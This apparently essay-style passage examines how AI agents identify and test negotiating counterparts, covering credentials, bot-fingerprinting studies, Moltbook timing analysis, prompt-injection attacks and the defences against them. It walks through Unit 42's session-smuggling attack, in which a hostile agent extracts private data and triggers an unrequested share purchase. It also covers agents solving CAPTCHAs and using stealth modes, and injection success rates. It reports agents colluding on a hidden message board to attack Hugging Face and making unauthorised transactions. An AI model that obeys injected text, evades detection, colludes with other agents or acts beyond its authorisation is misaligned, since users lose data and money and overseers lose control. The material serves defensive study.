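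Another problem is how to show that one agent acts with another's permission. The IETF discussed this at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). The working group that maintains OAuth, a standard that lets a program use somebody's account without their password, held a joint session with a group that works on identities for software running across several systems. A separate exploratory session considered how to trace actions through a chain of delegation. The sessions were about what to standardise, so an agent can't yet expect a counterpart to present credentials based on any resulting standard.

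Flanagan separates identity from authority. Knowing which software made a request reveals little about whether it has permission, and an agent can prove that it has permission without revealing who granted it. The joint session also discussed the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. A seller's agent that creates a subagent to haggle raises both issues, since the buyer may need to know whether the subagent can agree to a price but not which copy of the software it is.

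### Accountable but not necessarily responsive

These credentials help establish who is accountable for an agent's conduct, but not whether the agent adjusts that conduct to what the other party does. A large retailer could hold all of them and still sell every bicycle at a fixed price. A tit-for-tat program could reciprocate every concession even if its card were unsigned and its owner unknown.

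Identity still matters for reciprocity because a seller can't reward a buyer's earlier cooperation unless it recognizes the buyer. The important credentials here are the ones the buyer's agent presents. If they don't link one visit to the next, even a tit-for-tat seller has to start over each time.

The identity must also be specific enough to distinguish users. If a seller keeps a single record for all of OpenAI's agents, one user's generosity barely affects how the seller treats that user. An identifier for each user would solve this problem, but Flanagan warns that such identifiers could let different services link a person's activities, such as searching for housing and managing an illness.

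A card could also describe how its agent negotiates. A2A lets developers add extensions to a card, each with its own identifier and settings. The specification's examples handle citations and locations. The bicycle seller's extension could specify that the agent lowers its price by a dollar for every dollar the buyer adds, until it reaches a secret floor.

By itself, this declaration would be cheap talk, game theory's term for a free, non-binding message. A seller that lowers its price on a timer would benefit from making the same declaration, because buyers would raise their bids in return for price cuts that were coming anyway.

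A precise declaration is at least easy to test. Suppose the buyer chooses each raise at random from $1 to $8, in whole dollars. A seller that follows the declared rule matches every raise until it reaches its floor. A script doesn't respond to the raise, so its chance of matching is at most 1 in 8 for one raise and 1 in 64 for two in a row. If the buyer starts from even odds, two matches before the floor bring the odds that the seller is responsive to at least 64 to 1, past the threshold of 20 to 1. Reaching that threshold took about 23 rounds in the earlier example, where the seller was less predictable. If the seller is a script, the two raises cost the buyer at most $9 on average.

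However, a dishonest seller could match the first two raises and then stop. A penalty would give it less reason to do so. Suppose breaking the declared rule earns the seller g per sale, and the buyer can prove the breach with probability q and collect a penalty F. Cheating is then unprofitable if qF is greater than g. In the first bicycle example, the buyer lost $20 by mistaking the timer for a reply. If one buyer in ten could prove such a deception, the penalty would have to be more than $200, the bicycle's original asking price. A marketplace could require sellers to deposit the penalty in advance.

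A signed card would help the buyer prove that the seller declared the rule, because the signature also covers the extensions. But the buyer would also have to prove how the seller responded to its bids, and A2A provides signatures for cards but not for messages. Both sides would therefore need to sign their offers, perhaps through another extension. For a simple negotiating program, the code attestation described in the previous section could replace the penalty.

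A missing declaration is not yet evidence of anything, because there is only one valid card for every 116,000 domains. If declarations that buyers could check became common, a seller without one would look suspicious, since responsive sellers would usually gain by making them.

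## What bot detection can and cannot show

Few counterparts have an agent card, but all software leaves traces when it connects to other software. Websites have long used these traces to tell people from bots, which researchers call fingerprinting. In 2026, several groups tested whether fingerprinting also works on AI agents.

### What a website can see

Suppose the bicycle's seller runs an ordinary website and the buyer's agent opens it in a browser. The site gets five kinds of evidence about its visitor, roughly in this order.

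| Layer | What the site sees | What this can give away |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The visitor's internet address and the company that runs that network | Whether the visitor connects from a home or a data centre |
| TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS | An opening message that lists the encryption methods the visitor's software supports | Which browser or programming library made the connection |
| HTTP headers | Labels on each request, such as the browser's name and preferred language | Software that claims to be a browser it isn't |
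| Browser features | Screen size, fonts, processor cores and other details that a script in the page can read | Automation tools and oddly configured cloud machines |
| Behaviour | Typing, scrolling and mouse movements | Whether a person is at the controls |

The simplest bots are scrapers such as cURL, which download a page without opening a browser. They can't run the page's scripts, and their TLS messages look different from those of Chrome or Firefox. Scripted browsers are real browsers that follow steps a programmer wrote in advance. Their TLS messages look right, but tools such as Selenium and Playwright normally leave on a flag that websites can use to detect that a program is in control.

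Language-model agents often control a browser with the same tools as fixed scripts, but choose each step as they go. An agent on its user's own computer shares the user's IP address and browser, so the first layers of detection may not tell the two apart. Cloud agents are easier to recognise because they run on machines that few people have.

### CAPTCHAs and other barriers

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues built nine protected versions of a website and an unprotected one for comparison. They sent three scrapers, three scripted browsers and six language-model agents to each version. Most of the agents had to read a code that changed with every visit and submit it in a form, so they could not use a stored copy of the page.

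Some of the barriers were weak. Only one of the twelve tools obeyed robots.txt, a file that site owners use to ask bots to stay away. A computing puzzle that the visitor's browser had to solve stopped only the three scrapers. The free bot blockers from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, let even cURL through, probably because the requests came from a university's addresses rather than a data centre's.

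CAPTCHAs are tests meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores visitors on their traces instead of showing them a puzzle, and all three scripted browsers passed it. Prosopo's CAPTCHA, which can require visitors to click in the right place, stopped all three scripted browsers and most of the agents. It was solved by ChatGPT's agent, the open-source agent OpenClaw, and Claude for Chrome running on Sonnet 4.5. The last two passed all nine sets of defences.

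Passing a CAPTCHA is no longer good evidence that a visitor is human. It was never conclusive, because bot operators could pay people to solve the puzzles. Failing one isn't very informative either. Using the same Opus 4.5 model, OpenClaw succeeded, while Claude for Chrome found the right place to click but didn't manage the click. Fayolle and colleagues tested only two CAPTCHA products with their default settings, but stronger models have since come out, so today's agents probably pass more often.

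An agent that gets past a barrier can still be detected. Every tool that Fayolle and colleagues tested left traces that distinguished it from the others, and attempts at disguise often made the tools easier to detect. Two of the agents, Crawl4AI and Browser Use, passed reCAPTCHA v3 normally but failed it in stealth mode. Crawl4AI's stealth mode reported its notification setting as "default", a value that real browsers don't use. Browser Use's cloud service normally connects through home internet addresses, but its stealth mode connected from data centres. A reputation service flagged 98% of the stealth visits as coming from abusive addresses, compared with 2% without stealth. Disguise did sometimes help, as Crawl4AI got past Cloudflare's bot-blocking tools only when disguised.

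### How agents type, scroll and click

A website can tell agents from people by their behaviour, even when the agents' browsers look ordinary. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. Each agent made about 1,000 visits. Every agent's mouse pointer jumped straight to whatever the agent clicked, instead of moving across the page as a person's does. The students typed far more slowly and unevenly than any agent.

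The agents also differed from one another. Manus pressed keys about 1.4 milliseconds apart. Claude for Chrome filled in text fields without pressing any keys, unless the instructions told it to type. ChatGPT's agent pasted text with Ctrl+V even when it reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded six agents, 30 people and three traditional web crawlers on pages designed to bring out such differences. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel, and only two of the agents, AutoGen and Browser Use, clicked it. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical network traces, but their mouse and keyboard activity distinguished them.

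All three studies trained classifiers to identify the visitor. The table lists their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. A score is high only if the classifier finds most of each visitor's sessions and rarely mistakes other visitors' sessions for that visitor's.

| Evidence used | Fayolle and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 0.54 | | |
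| TLS | 0.42 | | 0.74 |
| HTTP headers | | | 0.79 |
| Browser features | 0.93 | 0.82 | |
| Timing of requests | | | 0.85 |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse | | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| All the study's evidence together | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The near-perfect scores come from favourable conditions. Each classifier chose from a short list of visitors it had already seen in training, so it could not identify a new agent. The people were also easier to recognise than they would be on the open web. Fayolle and colleagues made the human visits themselves on two laptops, and everyone in Kang and colleagues' study used the researchers' equipment. A classifier could therefore have seemed to recognise humans when it was only recognising those machines. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by having students use their own computers.

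Some of the behavioural evidence also depends on the task. Four of Kang and colleagues' six agents skipped the last page in all 30 of their sessions, and the classifier's inputs included which pages a visitor had opened. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser features brought the score back to at least 0.93.

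Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, but didn't test its paid products. The free controls fully blocked only Manus, which identifies itself to Cloudflare, while the other six agents finished their tasks. FP-Agent recognised all seven, but it had trained on hundreds of visits from each.

Fingerprints go out of date as developers change their agents. ChatGPT's agent pasted text in Wang and colleagues' experiment but entered it character by character in Kang and colleagues' later one, where it ran on GPT-6.1 Sol.

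### Which model is behind the agent

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, asked whether a website could tell which model an agent was running on. They connected 14 models to the web through the same harness, the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes, and gave them research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon. A script in the page recorded what each model did and when.

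The most recognisable model, Seed 2.0 Lite, reached an F1 score of 0.96 on one set of tasks. The average over all the models and tasks was about 0.75, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The average rose from 0.27 after ten recorded events to 0.72 after a hundred. The most useful clues were about timing, such as how long a model waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied.

Random delays between actions made the original classifier perform much worse. After Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained it on delayed sessions, it mostly recovered by relying on what the models clicked. Changing the harness reduced performance more. A classifier trained with one harness did little better than chance with another, although training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The fingerprint is therefore specific to a model in a particular harness, and a seller could make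 a familiar model unrecognisable for a time by putting it into new software.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could detect that a visitor was not one of the models it had been trained to identify. It usually did slightly better than chance. On three of the four sets of tasks, it did worse than chance with Seed 2.0 Lite, which was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on it.

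### When the agent is the visitor

All of these methods collect their evidence on the website's side. The seller can record the address, browser and clicks of the buyer's agent, but the agent learns much less about the seller. It can see the address and TLS reply of the seller's server, but these may belong to a hosting company or to a service that stands in front of the site. One such service, Cloudflare, served 22.7% of websites in May 2026, according to a survey that Fayolle and colleagues cite. The agent can't watch the seller type, but it can see what the replies say, how they are worded and how long they take.

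Reply times can rule out some explanations of how a reply was produced. A language model writes a reply piece by piece, so longer replies usually take longer. If the seller's software returns 200 words in a twentieth of a second, it is almost certainly sending prewritten text. A delay that grows with the length of the reply suggests that something is composing the text. A seller who answers only between nine and five may be a person.

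A slow reply proves very little, because one extra line of code can make a script wait ten milliseconds per word, plus a random amount to make the delay look natural. Faking a fast reply is harder, since a language model can't write faster than its hardware allows. The agent should therefore give more weight to a very fast reply than to a slow one, but a fast reply shows only that nobody composed the text on the spot. It doesn't rule out a responsive counterpart, since a tit-for-tat program also answers in milliseconds.

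Contradictions are often more useful than speed, as they were with the stealth browsers. If a seller writes "let me check with my manager" and returns after exactly 30 seconds every time, the delay probably comes from a timer rather than a conversation with a manager.

The agent can also check wording by asking the same question in two separate conversations and comparing the answers. Identical paragraphs suggest a template, although a language model can also repeat itself if its developer has turned off the randomness in its word choice. A script can avoid detection by picking from twenty versions of each sentence, or by having a cheap language model rephrase its template.

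The agent can also test whether wording affects the price, for example by sending the same $155 bid as a sentence, as a list and with a spelling mistake. A simple script will either quote the same price each time or fail to read one of the messages. A language model may quote different prices, since the format of a prompt alone can greatly change how often some models cooperate. If the price changes with the wording, a model is probably helping to set it, though a script that adds random amounts to its prices could look similar for a few messages. When the agent varies its bid, it should keep the wording fixed, because otherwise it can't tell which change moved the price.

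Lugoloobi and colleagues describe an earlier tool, LLMmap, that sends carefully chosen questions to an application and identifies the model behind it from the answers. It was right more than 95% of the time across 42 model versions. Of the methods here, it comes closest to what a buyer's agent could do from its own side.

An agent can correctly detect a language model and still miss the script that sets the price. Suppose the seller's software takes its price from the hourly timer and gives it to a language model, along with the buyer's last message and an instruction to announce the price politely. The replies will be fluent and varied, take a plausible time to arrive and mention the buyer's $155. LLMmap might identify the model correctly. The price will still drop by $10 an hour whatever the buyer bids.

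Such a wrapper takes very little work to build. Kang and colleagues estimate that TLS is the hardest layer for a web agent to fake, because faking it requires changes deep inside the browser, and that timing and headers are easier. They didn't test these estimates. A seller who only sends text doesn't need to fake the hard layers.

A response to the buyer's bids is harder to fake than a style. Software that passes the earlier test with random raises is responsive for as long as it keeps matching them, so a few probes of the price are better evidence of responsiveness than any amount of evidence about style.

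The agent can still use fingerprinting to decide when to repeat those probes. If a seller's replies have always taken about two seconds and suddenly arrive in a twentieth of a second, the owner may have replaced the software. The agent can watch for such changes without conceding anything. But the price rule can change while the style stays the same, so the agent shouldn't take a steady style as proof that the rule hasn't changed.

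### Moltbook

Moltbook shows how hard it can be to tell from an account's posts what is behind it. It opened in late January 2026 as a social network where only AI agents could post. Within days, its agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. Many people took this as a sign of what AI agents do when left alone.

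Researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but about 17,000 human accounts ran them all. The news site 404 Media found that the flaw let people post as any agent they liked. A reader couldn't know whether a language model had chosen to write a post, a person had told the model to write it, or a script had sent it.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University, used timing to try to separate these cases. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, which has a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent at set intervals of four hours or more to read the site and perhaps post. But a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore measured how regular each account's posts were by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap.

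For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a ratio of about 0.2. An account that posts four times in half an hour and then waits most of a day might have gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 15.6 hours, which also average 4 hours but give a ratio of about 1.7. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people.

Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also looked for the first account to post about each of six topics that had attracted attention, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. The first accounts to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all had irregular timing.

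The method can't tell an autonomous agent from a fixed script. A ten-line program that posted the same advertisement every four hours would have a ratio near 0, so the method would classify it as autonomous. It would classify an agent that posted whenever something caught its attention as human, because the timing would be irregular. Regular timing shows that a clock controls the posts, as one controls the hourly markdown on the bicycle.

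Li had no list of accounts known to be autonomous or human-run, so the main check on the method came from the security breach that forced Moltbook offline for what Li gives as 44 hours. (The exact times in the paper are about 68 hours apart, but 44 fits if the site closed on 1 February, the date in another passage.) The site had cancelled every agent's login by the time it reopened, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. Li attributes this to people who were actively steering their agents noticing first.

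Two problems weaken that evidence. The 36.9% comes from a version of the paper dated five days before the revised one, which raises the overall share to 54.8% without updating the comparison. Another passage in the revised version gives the opposite account, in which the regular agents resume before their owners return.

The outage may have made regular agents look irregular. An agent that posts exactly every four hours might have one gap of 48 hours because the site was down. With ten normal gaps and the long one, its average gap is 8 hours and its ratio is about 1.6, so it counts as human-influenced. The accounts that came back quickest were probably also the most likely to have posted before the outage, and so to have such a gap. Li doesn't mention excluding the outage when describing the calculation in the earlier version. If it was included, part of the 87.7% could be a product of the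 method.

The earlier version reported two other supporting patterns. Accounts with irregular timing posted somewhat more promotional material, and their owners more often had no followers on Twitter. Neither pattern held in the revised version, which used more data but a cruder measure of content.

Li's evidence of coordination is more convincing. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of those Li had collected by 5 February, and nearly all those with a readable timestamp were posted that day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one operator probably ran all four with a script. Their share of comments then fell to 0.5%, and other accounts with different timing partly replaced them, so a filter that looked for 12-second gaps would soon have been useless.

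These four accounts also posted more varied comments than the others did. The average similarity between an account's own comments was 0.157 for the four and 0.258 for the rest. An agent that judged its counterparts by how rarely they repeated themselves would have rated the four accounts above the ordinary agents.

The rate at which accounts answered each other is more relevant to responsiveness. When one account commented on another's post, the second commented on one of the first's posts only about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% for similar exchanges in human social networks. The four accounts may have lowered this figure by commenting on thousands of strangers' posts. Even a high figure wouldn't have shown that the agents were responding to one another, because two accounts that comment on everything will comment on each other's posts.

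## Prompt injection and counterparts that respond in order to attack

A seller that keeps matching random raises is almost certainly responding to the buyer's bids, but the test doesn't show why. The seller may want to sell a bicycle, or to keep the agent talking until the agent gives away something worth more than a few dollars. Agents built on language models are especially vulnerable to a hostile seller because they can mistake its words for instructions.

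### How a reply becomes an instruction

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. When a web form asks for a price, a well-written program stores whatever the visitor types as a price and never runs it as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the seller's latest message as one sequence of text, and it uses the whole sequence to work out what to write next. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to obey its user and not strangers. But the software doesn't enforce this learned habit, so the model sometimes follows a stranger's message that reads like an instruction. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) traces the poisoning of agent cards to the same lack of separation.

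Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward private messages. When the user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, it reads the hidden text and may comply. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people, and any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is at risk.

Prompt injection changes how much an agent can lose. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst a hostile counterpart can do is defect, and the agent never scores less than 0 in a round. A counterpart that sends text can try to change the agent's goals, and the possible loss then depends on everything the agent has access to.

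### Planted texts and live attackers

The email is a fixed script. An agent would be wrong to stop being cautious once it has identified a script, because text that never reacts can still influence what its reader does.

A live attacker chooses each message based on the agent's replies. It can be as responsive as a tit-for-tat player, so it will pass any test of responsiveness that it has a reason to pass.

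Suppose the buyer's agent initially believes there is a 60% chance that the seller is a harmless script, a 39% chance that it is honest and responsive, and a 1% chance that it is an attacker who will match raises to keep the agent talking. The seller then matches two random raises, which a script would do with probability at most 1 in 64. The chance that the seller is honest and responsive rises to about 95%, but the chance that it is an attacker also rises, from 1% to 2.4%, because the matches are evidence against a script but not against an attacker.

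Matching the buyer's concessions may cost the attacker nothing. An honest seller that cuts its price by $5 receives $5 less when the sale goes through, but a fraudster with no bicycle to sell can cut the price as often as the buyer likes. A price cut is therefore evidence that the seller responds to bids, but not that it will deliver the bicycle.

### Session smuggling

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack by a responsive counterpart. In this attack, which the team called agent session smuggling, a hostile agent receives a request from another agent and slips extra messages into the conversation before answering.

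The demonstration used two agents connected through A2A. A user asked a financial assistant for their investment portfolio and profile, then for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed the news request to a research assistant, which played the attacker. Before answering, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, as if to clarify the request. The financial assistant answered them and gradually disclosed its instructions, the tools it could use and the user's earlier conversation. Its log has 17 entries between the original request and the final answer.

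In a second test, the research assistant again delivered the news summary, but its extra messages also led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, information extracted in the first test. They watched both exchanges on a developer's screen showing every step. In an ordinary chatbot, the user would probably have seen only the news summary.

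The two tests were proofs of concept, and Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use at the time. The attack could work over any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation and remember it, and it doesn't rely on a flaw in A2A. Unit 42 didn't report how often it succeeds, so the tests show only that the attack is possible.

The research assistant was a good counterpart by most of the signs discussed so far. It responded to the financial assistant's messages and supplied what was requested, so the session would have counted as a success in a record of completed tasks. But its questions were also probes, since each answer showed the attacker what the financial assistant was willing to disclose and therefore what to ask for next.

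### How often injection works

Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several families, so an attacker may not need to know which model it is attacking.

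Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, collects successful attacks into a benchmark. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 on a nearly identical set of attacks, though the two companies tested their models with different safeguards.

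The attacks in this benchmark are fixed texts. Anthropic also published results for an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same 40 coding tasks used to test it. The last column adds "probes", here meaning filters that inspect incoming text for instructions before the model acts on it.

| Model | Fixed attacks, 1 attempt | Fixed attacks, 15 attempts | Trained attacker, share of attempts that succeed | Trained attacker, with filters |
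|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

A low score against fixed attacks does not guarantee a low score against an attacker that has learned from experience. But the trained attacker had the advantage of practising on the exact task it would face, which real attackers can rarely do. The figures for Fable 5.1 also need correcting, because another safety filter had diverted about 64% of its requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. When a similar attacker targeted agents that operate a computer through its screen, it succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 2,800 attempts.

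Each reply an agent reads while testing a counterpart is another chance for a prompt injection to work, so a test that takes 23 rounds gives a hostile counterpart up to 23 chances.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools to use against AI agents. The same month, OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) reported that researchers at Pillar Security had manipulated agents in a Google software project into giving attackers unauthorized access. Google then fixed the problem. Neither report describes a hostile agent robbing a stranger's agent during a deal.

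### Favours, kinship and credentials

An attacker can get an agent to comply without giving it an order, by making its request look like part of a fair exchange. It might offer the agent an unrequested discount code, then ask for the user's phone number or the most the user would pay. An agent that keeps a simple tally of favours will conclude that it owes a favour in return. But the code may already have been public, and the agent would be returning the favour with information that belongs to the user.

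The case for reciprocity does not require the agent to repay a feigned favour. A past favour matters only as evidence of what the counterpart will do next, and that evidence is specific to the kind of favour. If a seller has matched two raises, the agent has learned how it sets prices, but not what it would do with a phone number. Extortionate strategies take an unfair share of the gains within the rules of the game, whereas an attacker who feigns a favour uses a small exchange to draw the agent into a different and much more valuable one.

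OpenAI tested how models respond to messages that appear to come from other agents. It gave each model a browsing task with no internet connection but access to a simulated message board. Posts on the board contained instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information, promising future favours or approving unauthorised access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of trials and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the figures don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

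The posts were a saved file, so the board was planted text that looked like a conversation. The request for a promise of future favours is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because the agent gives up nothing at the time, but the principal may have to honour the promise later.

Claims of shared identity can also influence a model, as they did in Long and Teplica's experiment. The effect depended heavily on how the prompts were worded, so an attacker couldn't rely on it, but making the claim takes no effort.

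Agents can pick up goals from one another without an outside attacker. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test found one another on a secret message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026)). OpenAI listed "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*.

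*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of more familiar sales tricks in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, talked to the businesses' agents and paid. Some businesses used manipulative descriptions containing invented awards, invented reviews, frightening claims about competitors, or one of two prompt injections. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business.

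The tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, the injections often diverted every payment to the manipulative business. The invented awards and reviews also increased payments to that business, especially from the two small models.

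These descriptions were planted texts, and none appealed to reciprocity. The study's other main finding is more relevant to responsiveness. Customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Even Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every trick, took the first offer every time in some conditions. If all the offers were equally good, the customers lost nothing by this. But buying from whoever answers first rewards speed, and a script can answer faster than any business that considers the request.

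Newer models resist planted instructions much better than those of 2025, but this doesn't necessarily make them better at resisting other appeals. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 on the fixed injection benchmark, but Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

### What each defence covers

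Unit 42's two tests are a useful way to compare defences, because one ended in a leak and the other in a purchase.

| Defence | Would it have prevented the leak? | Would it have prevented the purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the counterpart's text as information | Only if the agent also recognised that it shouldn't answer the questions | Yes, if the model never took the text as an instruction |
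| Checking requests against the original task | Perhaps not, because the questions looked like clarifications | Probably, because a news briefing requires no purchase |
| Confirmation through a separate channel | Only if disclosing data also required approval | Yes, if the user refused |
| Limits on what the exchange can trigger | Yes, if the software handling the exchange couldn't read the data | Yes, if it couldn't trade |

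The first defence is to treat everything a counterpart writes as information about the counterpart. If a seller writes that the agent must pay a deposit immediately, the agent learns that the seller wants a deposit, but it still has to decide whether its user would want to pay one. Developers train models to do this and add filters like those in the table of attack rates. The filters cut the trained attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%, but with 200 attempts per task, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 tasks.

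In a stricter version, a short program extracts the price from each message and passes only that number to the model. The number can't contain an instruction, but the agent will miss any other terms in the message, such as an offer of free delivery.

Unit 42 recommends that an agent record what its user asked for at the start, compare each of the counterpart's later requests with that record, and end the session if the conversation strays too far. This check can miss an attacker who stays on topic. For example, asking which companies the user has invested in would be reasonable before a market briefing, but the answer is private. If a language model does the checking, an attacker may be able to mislead that model too.

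For important actions, Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence, provided that the model can't influence the channel used to request it. The software around the model pauses and shows the user a fixed prompt or sends a notification to their phone. For a payment, the prompt should take the amount and recipient directly from the pending transaction, since a deceived model might describe it misleadingly.

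OpenAI's results suggest why the separate channel matters. The company tested models on office tasks designed to invite mistakes, with and without written instructions on when to ask the user for approval. The instructions reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The models still had to decide when to ask, and sometimes they failed to ask. The instructions did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without them and 4.5% with them.

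Limits work even when the model has been completely deceived. Google gives the example of a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, where a bad decision changes records and moves money. Ordinary code could refuse any refund that exceeds what the customer paid. Similarly, an agent that haggles over a bicycle needs no access to its user's email, and the payment system can enforce the $200 limit.

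A system can also limit an agent by judging each action. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines filters on incoming text with a second system that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 10 of 110 browser scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Red-teamers had developed those attacks against an older model, so the result doesn't show how well auto mode would work against an attacker who could adapt to it.

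Signed agent cards make it harder to impersonate a trusted company, but as Unit 42 acknowledges, they don't help if somebody has taken over that company's agent.

### Probing a counterpart that may be hostile

The test with random raises needs only one number from each reply. Ordinary code can choose the raise, extract the seller's new price and update the odds without the language model reading anything the seller wrote. If a seller claims to have matched a raise but leaves its price unchanged, the code records no match. Running the test in code also prevents the seller from persuading the model to skip a round or to stop while the results look good. The text that one agent injected in the MIT competition would not have affected this test, because the model would not have read it.

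The agent should also probe only with information it can safely reveal. A bid is suitable because the seller has to see it anyway and the agent can usually withdraw it before the sale, whereas the agent can't take back a spending limit, a deadline or a home address. Nor should the agent share a secret to see whether the counterpart will share one in return, because the counterpart can make one up, as the fraudster made up a bicycle.

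A buyer that raises its offer to $190 during a test also shows the seller that it can pay at least $190. A buyer with a $200 limit can keep the seller uncertain about that limit by starting at $155 and making two random raises of at most $8 each, since its bid then goes no higher than $171.

Filters can keep checking for injections during the test, but how strongly an alarm suggests an attack depends on how often the filter flags harmless messages. The seller from the earlier example, which has matched two raises, has a 2.4% chance of being an attacker. If a filter flags one in five of an attacker's messages and one in a thousand harmless ones, a single alarm raises that chance to about 83%, and the agent should end the conversation. If the filter instead flags one in twenty harmless messages, as GPT-5.5 did with real agent cards, the chance rises only to about 9%. The agent can then keep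 only the price from the flagged message and continue the test.

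## How much to offer while unsure, and how to treat a known script

An agent usually has to make its first offer before it has tested its counterpart. Whether that offer should be generous depends on how likely the counterpart is to reciprocate and how long they will deal with each other. For the prisoner's dilemma, one formula combines both factors.

### How sure the agent needs to be

Suppose the counterpart plays tit for tat with probability q and otherwise always defects. The agent can either defect in every round or cooperate in the first round and then copy the counterpart's last move. Each round counts d times as much as the one before it, to account for the chance that the game ends and any preference for early points.

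Against tit for tat, copying leads to steady cooperation, worth R/(1 − d). Always defecting earns T once and P in every later round. The gain from cooperating is therefore

G = R/(1 − d) − T − dP/(1 − d)

Against always defect, the copying agent gets S instead of P in the first round and defects from then on. Its loss is only

L = P − S

Cooperating is better on average if qG is greater than (1 − q)L, which means that

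q > L/(L + G)

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, L is 1. The table gives the other values. The expected number of rounds applies if d is only the chance of another round.

| d | Expected rounds | G | Cooperate if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6 | 1/7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16 | 1/17 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 196 | 1/197 |

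When d is 0.9, an agent that is 94% sure it faces a defector should still open with cooperation. It could gain 16 points and risks losing one, because it stops cooperating as soon as the counterpart defects. The same thresholds apply if grim trigger replaces tit for tat, since an agent that never defects first gets the same score against both.

The formula compares only two plans, and a third sometimes beats both. When d is 0.6, an agent that knows it faces tit for tat gets 7.5 points by cooperating throughout, but 7.8 by alternating defection and cooperation. Axelrod's analysis showed that cooperating throughout is the best reply to tit for tat only if d is at least 2/3.

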